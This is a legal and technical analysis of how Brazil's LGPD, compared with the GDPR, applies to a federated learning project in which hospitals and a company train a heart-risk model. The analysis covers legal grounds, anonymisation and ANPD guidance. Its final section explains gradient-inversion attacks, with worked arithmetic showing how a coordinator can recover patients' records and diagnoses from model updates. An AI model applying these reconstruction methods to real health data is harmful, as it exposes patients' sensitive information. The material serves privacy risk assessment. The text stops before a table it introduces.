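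The public-policy ground is for the public administration and allows shared processing of data needed to carry out policies laid down in laws or regulations. For ordinary data, Article 7 also accepts policies supported by contracts or cooperation agreements, but Article 11, which governs sensitive data, does not. Paraná relied on a resolution signed by its education secretary, which the ANPD rejected as too low in rank to justify collecting a million children's biometrics. The ANPD wanted a regulation made under powers delegated by law or, preferably, a formal law. The public hospital in the example therefore could not create a ground by signing an agreement with the company. It would need something like a state or federal cardiovascular programme with its own legal basis.

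### Who counts as a research body

The most promising legal ground covers studies by a research body, which must anonymise the sensitive data whenever possible. Maciel and colleagues count basic and applied research of a historical, scientific, technological or statistical kind as "studies", so training and testing a risk model easily qualifies as a study.

"Research body" is much narrower. It covers only public entities and non-profits with a research mission, so it excludes the company. It would also exclude a foreign university, because the non-profit must be constituted under Brazilian law and have its seat in Brazil. Maciel and colleagues recognise that organisations outside the definition also do research and expect them to adopt proportionate safeguards, but those organisations still need another legal ground.

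The research ground covers studies that a research body carries out, so whether it extends to a company working with a qualifying hospital depends on whose study it is. If the company chose the question, designed the model and owned the result, while the university hospital supplied only the records and the electricity for training, it would be difficult to describe the study as the university's. The case for coverage is stronger if the university's researchers decide what to study, control the protocol and publish the findings, and the company only runs the server for them.

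Hospitals in a federation usually train on coded records, which remain personal data. The duty to anonymise would also require the university hospital to explain why it could not go beyond coding. One reason might be that researchers must link a blood pressure reading to a heart attack eight years later.

The choice between research and consent also matters to patients. A patient who consented can withdraw, but a research body may refuse a request to stop processing and delete the data if it weighs the interests and finds that the public interest prevails. Maciel and colleagues insist that it give reasons tied to the particular study. The ANPD wants one ground per purpose partly because a hospital that asked for consent should not switch to another ground when a patient says no.

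### Article 13 and studies that stay in-house

Article 13 confines the data in public-health studies to the research body and bars transfers to third parties. The research body must use the data strictly for the study, keep them in a controlled and secure environment, and anonymise or pseudonymise them whenever possible. It may not reveal personal data in what it publishes.

At first sight, Congress's rule confining data to the institution seems well suited to federated learning. In an ordinary multicentre study, someone has to send records to another party. In a federated study, each research body keeps its database in its own secure environment and still learns from the others' patients. This is an advantage under such a rule, and a much better legal argument for federated learning than the claim that the LGPD forbids pooling.

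Federated learning isn't the only way to comply with Article 13, because the article lets research bodies receive data as well as keep them. Maciel and colleagues give the example of a municipal health department that passes records of confirmed infections to a research body for a public-health study, which they consider compatible with the original purpose of collection. By the same reasoning, the university hospital could receive the public hospital's records and train an ordinary model on the combined data, but it could not pass the records on.

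Sending an update to the coordinator breaks Article 13's ban on transfers if the update is personal data, and is closer to publishing a result if it isn't. A strict lawyer would point out that each update is calculated from the patients in the database, and that the ban has no exceptions. But Article 13 also regulates the publication of results, which implies that something will leave the institution. Cardiologists have long published risk formulas with their coefficients, which are equivalent to a model's weights, and nobody regards this as a transfer of the patients' records. An update looks like an early, unpolished result of the same kind, except that it goes out every round and reflects one hospital's patients, perhaps only a few thousand of them.

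Some projects could avoid part of the problem by choosing a different coordinator. The GDPR's definition of a third party excludes processors. The LGPD does not define the term, but similar reasoning might apply to a contractor that only runs the server on the university's instructions. It would not apply to another research body that received the updates for its own purposes.

The company in the example has a more basic difficulty, because the data may be used strictly for the purpose of the study. A model that clinics pay for is a product, even if a paper describes it. One could argue that the patients' records were used only for the study and that the sale came later. That would be more convincing if the university decided to make the model available only after seeing the results than if a sales plan existed before the first training round. This also assumes that predicting individual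 heart attacks is a study "in public health" rather than clinical research, which it probably is when the aim is prevention across a population.

### Health data and economic gain

Article 11, paragraph 4 bans sharing health data for economic advantage even when the training has a valid legal ground. Paragraph 3 also allows the ANPD to prohibit or regulate the sharing of any sensitive data for economic advantage.

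The ban applies only if controllers communicate or jointly use personal data about health with the aim of economic advantage. In the example, the company has that aim because it wants to sell the model, and it seems to be a controller because it decides enough about the project. Sending an update is a communication in any ordinary sense. So the outcome depends largely on whether the update is still personal data.

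The Paraná case is a reason for the hospitals to be cautious. The state's education department relied on a coded version of each face, which it said nobody could turn back into a picture. The ANPD answered that such a code may still be used to single out a pupil or match a new photograph, and that coding alone doesn't stop the data from being biometric.

If the update is personal data, the company needs an exception. The one for health care includes diagnostic and therapeutic support that benefits the patients, but the sharing must also permit either data portability at the patient's request or the financial and administrative transactions that result from the services. Read literally, the exception covers a laboratory billing a health plan but not model development. A looser reading treats the health services as exceptions in their own right, so the company could argue that a tool for detecting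 heart disease qualifies as diagnostic support. The company would want to know which reading the ANPD prefers before investing in a product.

Paragraph 5 prohibits operators of private health plans from processing health data to select risks when they sign up or exclude customers. An operator could be tempted to use a model that estimates the chance of a stroke within ten years for this purpose. The ban applies whether the operator trained the model centrally, trained it in a federation or bought it from the company, because the operator has to enter the applicant's health data to get a score. The paragraph applies only to operators of private health plans, so a life insurer would have to look to the rest of the law.

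### The six parties

Suppose private hospital A is a charity whose statutes include research, while B and C are run for profit. The possibilities for local training are then as follows.

| Party | Most plausible ground | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Public hospital | Research, if that is part of its mission; public policy, if a law or regulation creates the programme | An agreement with the company cannot replace the law |
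| University hospital | Research | The company's plan to sell the model |
| Private hospital A | Research | Showing that the hospital itself carries out the study |
| Private hospital B | Specific consent | Reaching 10,000 patients |
| Private hospital C | Specific consent | Reaching 5,000 patients |
| Company | Specific consent, if it needs a ground | It cannot use the research ground or legitimate interest |

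The company may need its own legal ground even though it never handles a record. If its decisions about the purpose and design make it a controller of the training inside the hospitals, a strict reading would require it to have a ground for that training, and consent is the only realistic one. The project might then need the consent of all 100,000 patients, including the university's. A looser reading would let the company rely on each hospital's ground. Redesigning the project so that the research bodies lead it and the company acts on their instructions would reduce the risk, but the company would lose some control over its product.

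The public hospital has an additional problem because the LGPD's definition of shared use requires specific authorisation when public and private bodies share data, and Articles 26 and 27 restrict what public bodies may pass to private ones. According to the ANPD's progress report on its rule-making, *Balanço Agenda Regulatória* (Machado and Vieira, 2026), the agency consulted the public on detailed rules for such sharing at the end of 2025 and was still analysing the replies in mid-2026.

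If Hospitals B and C gave up on obtaining consent and dropped out, the federation would keep 85,000 of its 100,000 records, and the single weight from the first round would change only from 0.269 to about 0.265. But Hospital C's patients develop heart disease for somewhat different reasons, and the model would lose the few records from which it could have learned about them.

### The European comparison

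Under the GDPR, a hospital needs both a legal ground in Article 6 and an exception to Article 9's ban on processing health data. Legitimate interest is a ground in Article 6 but not an exception in Article 9, so it cannot justify training on patient records by itself. The same is true in Brazil, where the ANPD treats Article 11 of the LGPD as the complete list of grounds for processing sensitive data, and legitimate interest is not on it.

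The GDPR and the LGPD treat research by companies differently. Article 9 of the GDPR has an exception for scientific research, whether or not the researcher makes a profit, if EU or national law provides for the research and includes safeguards. The GDPR's preamble expressly counts privately funded research. The company in the example might therefore qualify in an EU member state with a suitable research law. The European papers that describe companies and hospitals training together are a poor guide to what a company may do in Brazil.

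The EU is moving further in this direction. The 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space will let companies apply for permits to use health records for purposes that include training algorithms, mostly from March 2029. They will have to work in a secure processing environment, and the regulation forbids them to use the data to deny people insurance or raise their premiums. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest for AI, and would add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in a training set despite efforts to keep them out. That exception would have helped Meta more than a hospital that trains on sensitive data intentionally.

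### What the ANPD has still to decide

The ANPD has come closest to a final decision on sensitive data and machine learning in the Paraná case, which is unfinished. On 6 August 2026 the agency ordered the schools, as a preventive measure, to stop recording pupils' faces. In *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar*, Queiroz (2026) reported on 3 December that the agency had opened sanction proceedings and that the state had until 15 December to respond.

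The department sent its contractors photographs without names, under a contract that required them to delete the images afterwards. The ANPD's note was critical because the department's impact assessment described no way of checking the deletion and no controls to stop the supplier from using the pictures to train its own algorithms. This matters to anyone who trains models with a supplier, and the hospitals would be wise to write down how they will verify what the company does with their updates after the twentieth round.

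General rules are some way off. The ANPD's AI project, which began in May 2024, is meant to cover the legal grounds for training. An ANPD technical note (2025) compiled the responses to its consultation, and Machado and Vieira report that staff were still drafting the rules at the end of June 2026. The health-data project had only reached an exploratory study of its scope. It is meant to clarify what counts as health data, how far the health-care ground extends, and when controllers may share health data for gain. These are nearly all the points on which the position of hospitals B and C depends. AI is also one of four themes in the ANPD's enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027, so an investigation could come before the rules do.

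The draft of the ANPD's *Agenda Regulatória 2027-2028* keeps the health-data project and schedules its final approval for 2028. Its item on AI training also has a 2028 date and covers legitimate interest and safeguards for sensitive data, but only for generative AI. That item would not cover a 500-weight network that estimates stroke risk, and the draft has no separate item on training non-generative models.

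## When the law treats data as anonymised

The LGPD's bans on transferring public-health research data and on sharing health data for economic advantage apply to the hospitals' updates only if the updates are personal data. Articles 5 and 12 distinguish personal data from anonymised data, but Article 12 can be read in more than one way.

### The test in Articles 5 and 12

The current text of *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2018) defines anonymisation as the use of reasonable technical means, available at the time of processing, to remove any possibility of associating data with an individual, directly or indirectly. Because indirect association counts, deleting names from a table achieves little if age, postcode and diagnosis together identify one patient. *Boas Práticas em Anonimização e Pseudonimização para o Poder Público Carioca* (Carvalho, Moraes and colleagues,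 2025), a guide for Rio de Janeiro's city government, gives the example of a municipality with a single case of a rare disease, where data about that case cannot be anonymised.

Article 12 excludes anonymised data from the law unless somebody reverses the anonymisation using exclusively "own means" (*meios próprios*) or could reverse it with reasonable efforts. Under paragraph 1, deciding what is reasonable must take into account objective factors such as the cost and time of reversal with the available technologies, and the exclusive use of own means.

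Bioni (2020), in *Compreendendo o conceito de anonimização e dado anonimizado*, explains why the law needs the word "reasonable". Researchers keep finding ways to undo anonymisation, because data that identify nobody on their own can identify someone when combined. If any conceivable link to a person made data personal, Article 12 would exempt practically nothing.

On this account, available technology is roughly the technology in ordinary use. A commercial quantum computer went on sale in January 2019, but Bioni thought it too much to expect organisations to guard against one, since estimates put business adoption another five to ten years away. That period has since begun, so a careful organisation would have to reconsider the question. Storage also counts as processing under the LGPD, so if the company kept Hospital C's updates for ten years, they would have to pass the test throughout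 that time, against whatever tools existed at each point.

Under paragraph 2, data used to build the behavioural profile of a particular person may also count as personal data if that person's identity is known. The rule seems to be aimed at impersonal data that are later attached to someone, as when a shop applies a neighbourhood statistic to a named customer. A clinic's risk score for a known patient is personal data even without this rule.

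Paragraph 2 might also make the model's weights personal data, since the clinic used them to produce the score. That reading would turn every published risk formula into personal data as soon as a cardiologist used it. A court could avoid this result because the paragraph uses the word "may".

Paragraph 3 allows the ANPD to set standards and techniques for anonymisation and to check how secure they are, after consulting the national data protection council, an advisory body. The ANPD had set none when Carvalho's group wrote its guide.

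### Whose "own means"

Bioni reads Article 12 as two tests and treats data as anonymised only if they pass both. The objective test is whether somebody with state-of-the-art tools could reverse the process at a reasonable cost and in a reasonable time. The subjective test is whether a particular organisation could reverse it, given what it holds and can do. For example, a retail chain might remove names from its loyalty-card data to plan deliveries. An outsider may be unable to reverse this, but the chain still has the original database, so for the chain the data are only pseudonymised.

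The subjective test also extends to those who receive the data. In Bioni's example, several hospitals and clinics want to measure how well a treatment works. They share only profiles of patients grouped by similar characteristics, and repeated tests confirm that the anonymisation is up to date, which would satisfy the objective test. However, one of the hospitals may have treated a large part of the population in the study, or may have unusually advanced technology, and so be able to recognise people whom nobody else could. In the five-hospital federation, the public hospital, with 40,000 patients, is the most likely to be able to do this.

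Article 12 can also be read in other ways. In Portuguese, the exception for own means refers to anonymisation that somebody has reversed, whereas the exception for reasonable efforts refers to anonymisation that somebody could reverse. The European Commission kept this difference when it summarised the article in its January 2026 decision on Brazil. Taken literally, the wording would mean that an organisation's special ability to identify people does not matter until the organisation uses it, and by then patients would already have been identified.

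A narrower reading relies on paragraph 1, which lists the exclusive use of own means among the factors for deciding what is reasonable. The company could argue that this limits the inquiry to what it could do alone. Coded patient records would then be anonymised data in the company's hands as long as the hospitals kept the key. The European Commission describes the factor as the use of a controller's own means, although the Portuguese text does not say whose means they are.

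Bioni's reading protects patients best and leaves neither exception redundant. The narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the definition of anonymisation, which requires that the data lose even an indirect association with a person. It is also hard to reconcile with pseudonymisation, which Article 13 defines as processing that leaves a link through extra information the controller keeps separately. That definition expressly applies only to Article 13, on public-health studies, so it does not settle the question elsewhere. According to Bioni, Brazil's legislators mentioned pseudonymisation without properly integrating it into the law.

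### The ANPD's unfinished guide

The ANPD could settle much of this in its guide on anonymisation and pseudonymisation, which has been in preparation for years. It published a draft on 30 January 2024 and took comments until 28 February. *Anonymization and Pseudonymization* (2024), by the law firm Mayer Brown, summarises the draft's approach as risk management. An organisation estimates how likely it is that someone could identify people in the data, sets an acceptable limit, which need not be zero, documents the result and repeats the exercise as technology changes. The ANPD may ask to see the assessment during an investigation.

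The draft applies Article 12's two exceptions to different parties, so the organisation considers the controller's own means and the reasonable efforts that third parties might make. If the controller can reverse the process on its own, the data may be merely pseudonymised. This is close to Bioni's reading, because it counts what the controller could do as well as what it has done. The draft treats staff time as a cost alongside money. It does not use cybercrime or other illegal methods as a benchmark for what is reasonable.

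Mayer Brown also reports that anonymising data needs its own legal ground and must be compatible with the original purpose. Under the draft, a hospital would still have to comply with Article 11 even if it argued that training anonymises records by reducing 5,000 patients' data to 500 weights.

Some of the draft's advice is hard to apply to a model. Its example of a risk metric is k-anonymity, which requires each record in a table to match at least k − 1 others in every characteristic that could help identify a person, but a model update has no rows to compare. The techniques the draft lists, such as masking and blurring, suit tables and images, although adding noise can also work on an update.

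In consultation responses collected in the ANPD's *Contribuições no Documento Opine* (2024), organisations found weaknesses in the draft's wording. The Instituto Nacional de Proteção de Dados, a data protection association, quoted a passage stating that "irreversibly" anonymised data are no longer personal data and that organisations can keep them indefinitely. It worried that readers would think anonymisation excuses earlier unlawful processing, and asked for a clearer condition. The word "irreversibly" is also hard to reconcile with a method that accepts some remaining risk. Another respondent called absolute anonymity a utopia and praised the agency for not pursuing it.

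The association also wanted the guide to require that analysing anonymised data give the same results as analysing the original data. That would be a bad rule for federated learning, because the noise that protects patients also changes the model.

The draft has moved slowly since then. Machado and Vieira report that a final version had already reached the ANPD's board when it was returned to the drafting staff because of new information, which they do not describe, that had come up after the consultation. The staff analysed this information in Technical Note 24/2025 and sent the board a new draft, on which the board had not voted by 30 June 2026. In November, *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (Queiroz, 2026) still listed the criteria for anonymisation among the agency's unfinished work. Only two of the nineteen projects on the agency's 2025–2026 agenda were complete or closed by October.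 Its first president left in November after a six-year term, so the board that takes the decision may well have different members.

The guide would not be binding even when finished, and the hospitals would still need to show why their own updates pass the test. Until it is finished, they can measure those updates only against the statute and a draft.

### Who can identify the person under the GDPR

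Under Recital 26 of the GDPR's preamble, a person is identifiable if the controller or another person is reasonably likely to have and use the means to identify them, for instance by singling them out from a group. As in Brazil, the relevant factors include cost, time and available technology, but the recital also includes technological developments. Bioni treats these as the same objective factors that appear in the LGPD. The LGPD's phrase "own means" has no counterpart in the recital.

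For a decade, the Court of Justice of the European Union has considered when information held by others makes data personal. In *Breyer* (2016), German government websites had stored visitors' internet addresses, which only the visitors' internet providers could link to names. The Court held that the addresses could be personal data for the government because it had legal channels for obtaining the names, for example after a cyberattack. They would not be personal data if identifying the visitors was illegal or took disproportionate effort.

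The Court returned to the subject on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*, which Jacquemin discusses. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had taken over Banco Popular in 2017 and later invited its former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. The SRB replaced the commenters' names with codes, kept the table linking the two, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several commenters complained that the SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed, and the SRB challenged its decision in court.

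The Court held that the comments might be anonymous to Deloitte if it could not undo the coding or identify the authors in another way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. The SRB still had to tell the authors who would receive their data, because that duty depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments, and it could identify every one. The Court set aside a lower court's ruling in the SRB's favour and sent the case back.

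If a rule like the one in the judgment applied in Brazil, the hospitals could not leave the company out of what they tell patients merely because the company cannot recognise anyone. Deloitte's lack of a key is only a partial analogy, because the case concerned individual comments, each with a code that the SRB could look up. An update has no code, and no hospital holds a key that turns its 500 numbers back into patients. Whether an update counts as anonymised depends on whether the numbers, combined with what else the holder knows, reveal somebody.

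The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package would also write a version of this approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that is not reasonably likely to have the means to identify the person, even if another organisation could. It would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person. The Commission would gain the power to specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal for particular organisations.

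The EDPB and the Supervisor argued in a joint opinion in February 2026 that the change went well beyond the Court's case law and would weaken protection. Under the Court's judgments, data that a controller makes available to someone who can identify the people concerned can be personal for the controller too. The proposal would remove at least part of that rule. It becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council both adopt it.

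### When a trained model is anonymous

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator, the EDPB held that regulators must examine whether each model trained on personal data is anonymous, because its parameters can retain information about individuals. The Board rejected, as a general rule, some developers' argument that a model contains only statistical relationships and so can never be personal data.

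A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by statistical inference. The likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant. The Board judges both against the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. It also distinguishes between models open to the public and models only employees can reach, since the number and skill of potential attackers differ.

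The developer has to supply evidence that the model is anonymous. The Board's list includes how the developer selected and reduced the data, the training choices that limit memorisation, and the results of tests against known attacks. If a regulator cannot confirm from this documentation that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has failed to meet its accountability duty. A hospital that declares its model anonymous without such evidence would have difficulty defending the claim.

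"Insignificant" sounds stricter than Brazil's "reasonable efforts". In practice the difference may be small, because the Board still relies on Recital 26's factors of cost, time and technology. The opinion also predates the *SRB* judgment and puts more weight on what "another person" could do than on the position of one holder. For a model on sale to any clinic, the two approaches give largely the same result, because anybody may become a holder.

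### One hospital's update

The six parties do not see the same things, and the answer for Hospital C's patients depends partly on who is looking.

| Holder | What it receives | What else could help it identify a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Every update and every version of the global model | The training settings, each hospital's record count, skilled engineers |
| Another hospital | The global model after each round | Its own update, and records of patients it shares with Hospital C |
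| Outsider, such as a clinic or insurer | The finished model | Its own customers' records and anything it can look up or buy |

The company is best placed to recover information about patients from Hospital C's update. It knows the model that the hospital started from, the model that came back and how the training ran, so it can work backwards from the change in the weights. How often this reveals anything about an individual is a technical question, but it matters for the legal test that the company has all the information it needs to try. If engineers could recover personal information cheaply with published tools, the update is personal data on any reasonable reading of Article 12 of the LGPD and under Recital 26 of the GDPR.

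A model's design can determine whether the data count as anonymised, even without a sophisticated attack. If the model has an input for a rare heart disease, for example, the company could learn that Hospital C had treated somebody with it. If there was only one such patient, and a local newspaper had written about the treatment, the company could then identify the patient by comparing a few numbers and searching the web. The case for anonymity is much stronger for the Dutch model, which uses twelve common predictors.

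The company could strengthen its case that the data are anonymised by limiting its own ability to re-identify people. Bioni lists measures that reduce this risk, including contract clauses that prohibit re-identification, deleting the data as soon as the work is finished, and separating the staff who hold the data from those who could interpret them. Bioni also lists using a trusted recipient, a neutral body that combines data from several organisations so that none of them sees the others' contributions. A public university with no stake in the product could do this for the five hospitals, and the company would receive only the average.

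A contractual ban on re-identification helps less than it seems to in showing that an update is anonymised. The LGPD restricts what the company may do with an update that is personal data, but it largely stops applying if the update is anonymised, and the contract may then be all that prevents an attempt at re-identification. Lawyers who rely on the ban as evidence have to assume that the company will honour it.

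The other hospitals never receive Hospital C's update, but each can subtract its own contribution from the average and calculate the average of the rest. In the worked example, the average for one weight was 0.269. The public hospital knows that it contributed 0.120 of that, so the other four contributed 0.149 between them. Since they hold 60% of the records, their average weight is about 0.248. The public hospital cannot work out Hospital C's own weight, which was 0.40, from that average.

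If all four larger hospitals pooled their updates, they could work out Hospital C's. Together they contributed 0.249, which leaves 0.020 for Hospital C. Dividing by its 5% share gives 0.40, the weight it sent to the company. They could repeat this calculation for every weight in every round to reconstruct all of Hospital C's updates. Only then would they be in the same position as the company, with the added advantage of knowing many people in the region.

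An outsider would first have to obtain the update. If the only way was to break into the company's server, the ANPD's draft would exclude the break-in from the assessment of reasonable efforts, and *Breyer* suggests the same result. This result is uncomfortable because theft is one of the main dangers to health data. The exclusion would also cover only the theft itself. If the thief published the updates, researchers or insurers could study them without breaking into anything, and the company would have to reassess its own copies in light of the publication.

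### The global model

The finished model is the part of the project most likely to count as anonymised data. It has only about 500 weights and averages the training of five hospitals, and a clinic that buys it has no record of any individual update. Under the Board's opinion, the company would still have to test the model and keep the results. A rare-disease input would weaken the case here too, and a much larger model that could memorise individual patients would need a separate assessment.

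The company has the same 500 weights but also holds the updates that went into them. If it could identify a patient from the updates, having an anonymous final model would not help it. If it deleted the updates and the earlier versions of the model, its position would be closer to the clinic's. A hospital's position is somewhere between the two because it received twenty successive versions and can subtract its own contribution from each.

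Some outsiders already know part of a patient's data. An insurer that suspects a customer was a patient at Hospital C already knows the customer's age and perhaps blood pressure, and may only want to confirm that the customer was in the training data. That confirmation could reveal health information if everyone in the data had a particular disease. In a general cardiovascular study, it would reveal little more than that the customer had once been to the hospital.

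Suppose Hospital B had no valid ground for training because it never obtained its patients' consent, but the finished model is truly anonymous. Under the Board's opinion, the GDPR would not apply to using the model, and the unlawful training would not by itself make that use unlawful, provided it involved no personal data. Clinics do enter patients' data into the model, so they would still need a ground for that. The ANPD's draft is stricter. According to Mayer Brown, anonymising unlawfully obtained data does not make their use legitimate under the draft, and the firm's example is a company with illegal access to a hospital's health database. Hospital B has lawful access to its own records, so the example is not exact, but it would be unsafe to rely on anonymity to make up for the missing consent.

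### Where "own means" could change the answer

The European Commission described Brazil's approach to anonymisation as similar to the EU's, and in most cases the results will be the same. They could differ when identification is possible but hardly worth the effort, or when one data holder would need another's help to identify someone.

Suppose the company's engineers could identify a few of Hospital C's patients, but only with months of work and several million reais. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, a regulator would probably accept that nobody is likely to do this for a handful of blood pressure readings. Under Bioni's reading of the LGPD, the company's own ability to identify patients may be enough to make the updates personal data, whatever the cost. The LGPD would then be stricter than the GDPR, and strictest towards the companies with the best engineers. A court might soften this by applying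 the reasonableness factors to a company's own means, since paragraph 1 lists them together.

The narrow reading produces the opposite result when organisations could help each other. None of the four larger hospitals can isolate Hospital C's update exclusively by its own means, so on this reading each could treat what it knows as anonymised, even though the four share a project and could do the calculation together in an afternoon. European law would count their cooperation if it were reasonably likely, as the Court counted the internet provider's information in *Breyer*. Bioni would probably reach the same result, because the objective test still applies and the calculation costs almost nothing.

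In the Paraná schools case, the ANPD treated coded faces as biometric data. The case doesn't settle how the law treats model updates, because an update, unlike a face code, isn't made to recognise one person. But it does suggest that the agency will look beyond whether the original data can be rebuilt, so the hospitals have little reason to rely on the narrow reading.

Under the literal reading, a company's own means of reversing anonymisation matter only once somebody has used them. This creates a problem for conscientious companies, because the obvious way to meet the LGPD's accountability principle is to try to identify people from their own model updates. If a company's engineers identified a patient this way, they would have reversed the anonymisation by the company's own means, and those updates would be personal data from that day. A competitor that never ran the test could keep calling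 its updates anonymised unless somebody showed that the anonymisation could be reversed with reasonable efforts.

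## What can be recovered from model updates and trained models

Whether Hospital C's update counts as anonymised data depends partly on what someone could recover from it with reasonable efforts. Computer scientists have tested this by attacking federated systems since 2019, but they still disagree about how far their results apply to working projects. *SPEAR++* (2025), which presents one such attack, describes the vulnerability of real systems as still in dispute.

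### Recovering one patient by division

Suppose a hospital trains a logistic regression, a simple risk model, on a single patient aged 52 with a blood glucose of 180. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability of heart disease, here 0.6. The patient does have heart disease, which the record stores as 1, so the error is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.

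In logistic regression, the gradient for each weight is the error times the input, and the gradient for the bias is the error alone:

$$\text{age: } -0.4 \times 52 = -20.8 \qquad \text{glucose: } -0.4 \times 180 = -72 \qquad \text{bias: } -0.4$$

The coordinator receives gradients of −20.8 for age, −72 for glucose and −0.4 for the bias. It divides the first two by the third and recovers the patient's record, an age of 52 and a glucose level of 180. It also learns the diagnosis, because a predicted probability lies between 0 and 1, so the error can be negative only if the patient was ill.

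Sending updated weights instead of gradients doesn't hide the record. *Differential Privacy* (2025) points out that an attacker who knows or can estimate the size of the training step can work back to the gradient. In this example the attacker doesn't need the step size, because it cancels out when the change in the age weight is divided by the change in the bias. With a step of 0.01, the age weight changes by 0.208 and the bias by 0.004, which again gives 52. Training for longer on the same patient doesn't hide the record either, because every step changes the weights by some multiple of it.

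Including other patients in the update makes the first patient's data harder to recover. Suppose the hospital adds a healthy patient aged 70 with a glucose of 110, and the model gives this patient a risk of 0.2. The error for this patient is +0.2, and the hospital sends the average of the two patients' gradients.

| | Age | Glucose | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient from the patient aged 52 | −20.8 | −72 | −0.4 |
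| Gradient from the patient aged 70 | 14 | 22 | 0.2 |
| Average | −3.4 | −25 | −0.1 |
| Average divided by the bias average | 34 | 250 | |

The division now gives an age of 34 and a glucose of 250, a combination that matches neither patient. The coordinator has only three numbers to work out four measurements and two diagnoses, so many different pairs of patients would fit them.

Real training mixes far more than two records. In each round, the Rotterdam site in the Dutch study adjusted its weights hundreds of times on large batches of patients before sending anything. Every adjustment after the first started from weights that the coordinator never saw. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) cites the argument that large batches and many local steps make reconstructions less accurate and so reduce the practical risk.

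A rough count supports the same conclusion. Hospital C has 5,000 patients with twelve predictors each, or 60,000 measurements. It sends about 10,000 numbers over twenty rounds, so it is very unlikely that the company could rebuild every record. The count is little help in judging whether the company could learn something about one patient.

Averaging doesn't protect Hospital C's only patient with a rare disease if the model has an input for that disease. All the other patients contribute their error times zero, so the average gradient for that input is this patient's error divided by 5,000, or −0.00008 if the error is −0.4. The number is tiny, but its sign shows that the patient had heart disease. Training for many local steps doesn't hide this in a plain logistic regression, because the error for a patient with heart disease is negative at every step.

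### What attackers look for

*Ataques em Aprendizado Federado* (Cunha Neto, Nunes and colleagues, 2026), a textbook chapter for the Brazilian Computer Society, separates attacks that reconstruct content from attacks that infer whether somebody took part, what attributes people have, or which participant a record came from. The review *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence* adds the recovery of biometric patterns, which matters for eye scans because the LGPD lists biometric data as sensitive.

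Three kinds of attack matter most for the hospitals. A reconstruction attack rebuilds records from updates, as in the division above. Membership inference tests whether a particular person's record was in the training set, and the attacker normally needs to have that record already. Extraction recovers training data from the finished model by querying it or examining its weights.

Researchers also distinguish an "honest-but-curious" coordinator, which follows the agreed procedure but studies whatever it receives, from a malicious one, which alters the model before sending it out so that the updates reveal more.

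A company that analyses updates on its own server uses only what the hospitals gave it, but one that sends out a rigged model deceives them and would have trouble finding a legal ground under the LGPD for collecting records that way. Since the ANPD's draft guide does not use illegal methods as a benchmark for reasonable efforts, the hospitals could argue that rigged models don't count when they assess whether updates are anonymised. If the updates were personal data for some other reason, the hospitals would still have to guard against such models under the LGPD's security principle.

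### A coordinator that only observes

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced reconstruction by gradient matching in 2019. The attacker starts with a random guess at the training data, calculates the gradient that the guess would produce, and adjusts the guess a little at a time until its gradient matches the real one. Zhu and colleagues' published code worked on fairly simple networks. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues improved the reconstructed images by assuming that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and they attacked higher-resolution pictures on deeper networks.

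Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, recount this history and argue that it made the danger look greater than it is. They tested gradient matching on five modern image models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The test conditions favoured the attacker, which received the gradient from a single image and already knew the image's label. The attack recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one model, Swin-T. When that model's update covered two images, the reconstruction was almost entirely noise, and its structural similarity score fell from 0.39 to 0.11, where 1 means identical images.

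Valadi and colleagues strengthened the standard attack method and then repeated the attacks with many settings, so the attacks' failures are better evidence than one unsuccessful attempt. But they tested only one target image per setting and gave the attacker no learned knowledge of what such images usually look like. They also warn that common medical-imaging systems, with small networks and low resolution, resemble the older designs that leaked in their tests, so their conclusions don't extend to those systems. They did not test tables of patient data.

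Several image studies support the warning. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) tested five attacks on one unprotected model trained on small photographs. The similarity scores between reconstructed and original images ranged from 0.38 to 0.99, so a hospital that tried only the weakest attack would have badly underestimated the risk. The same paper found that an unprotected chest X-ray model was also vulnerable to reconstruction. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tested an attack on image models that developers adapt by training small add-on layers. The attack used what the gradients reveal about the position of each part of a picture, which raised similarity from 0.13 to 0.63 at a batch size of four. The improvement was smaller at batch sizes of 16 and 32.

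Reconstructed medical images are also hard to interpret, because one chest X-ray looks much like another. An attacker who knows what chests look like can produce a convincing picture without learning much about the patient. Valadi and colleagues note that earlier attacks on medical images relied heavily on such background knowledge. To show that an update contains personal data, a reconstruction would have to reveal something particular to the patient, such as a tumour or the shape of an old fracture.

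### Peeling a batch apart

The strongest recent evidence for concern comes from *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026), which describes an attack on a network whose first layer has 1,000 neurons. The attack recovers records by division instead of gradual guessing. Each neuron switches on for only some records, and the others contribute nothing to its gradient. If only one record in the batch switches a neuron on, dividing that neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient returns the record exactly, as it did for the patient aged 52.

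The attacker then calculates how much the recovered record added to the whole gradient and subtracts that amount. With that record gone, another neuron may have only one record left, which the attacker can then recover. In one batch of 256 records, successive rounds recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 records, 61 in total, before the process stalled. The attacker can check each recovered record without seeing the original data by testing whether it would have produced the gradient that the coordinator observed.

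The table gives the share of records that an observing coordinator recovered from one gradient.

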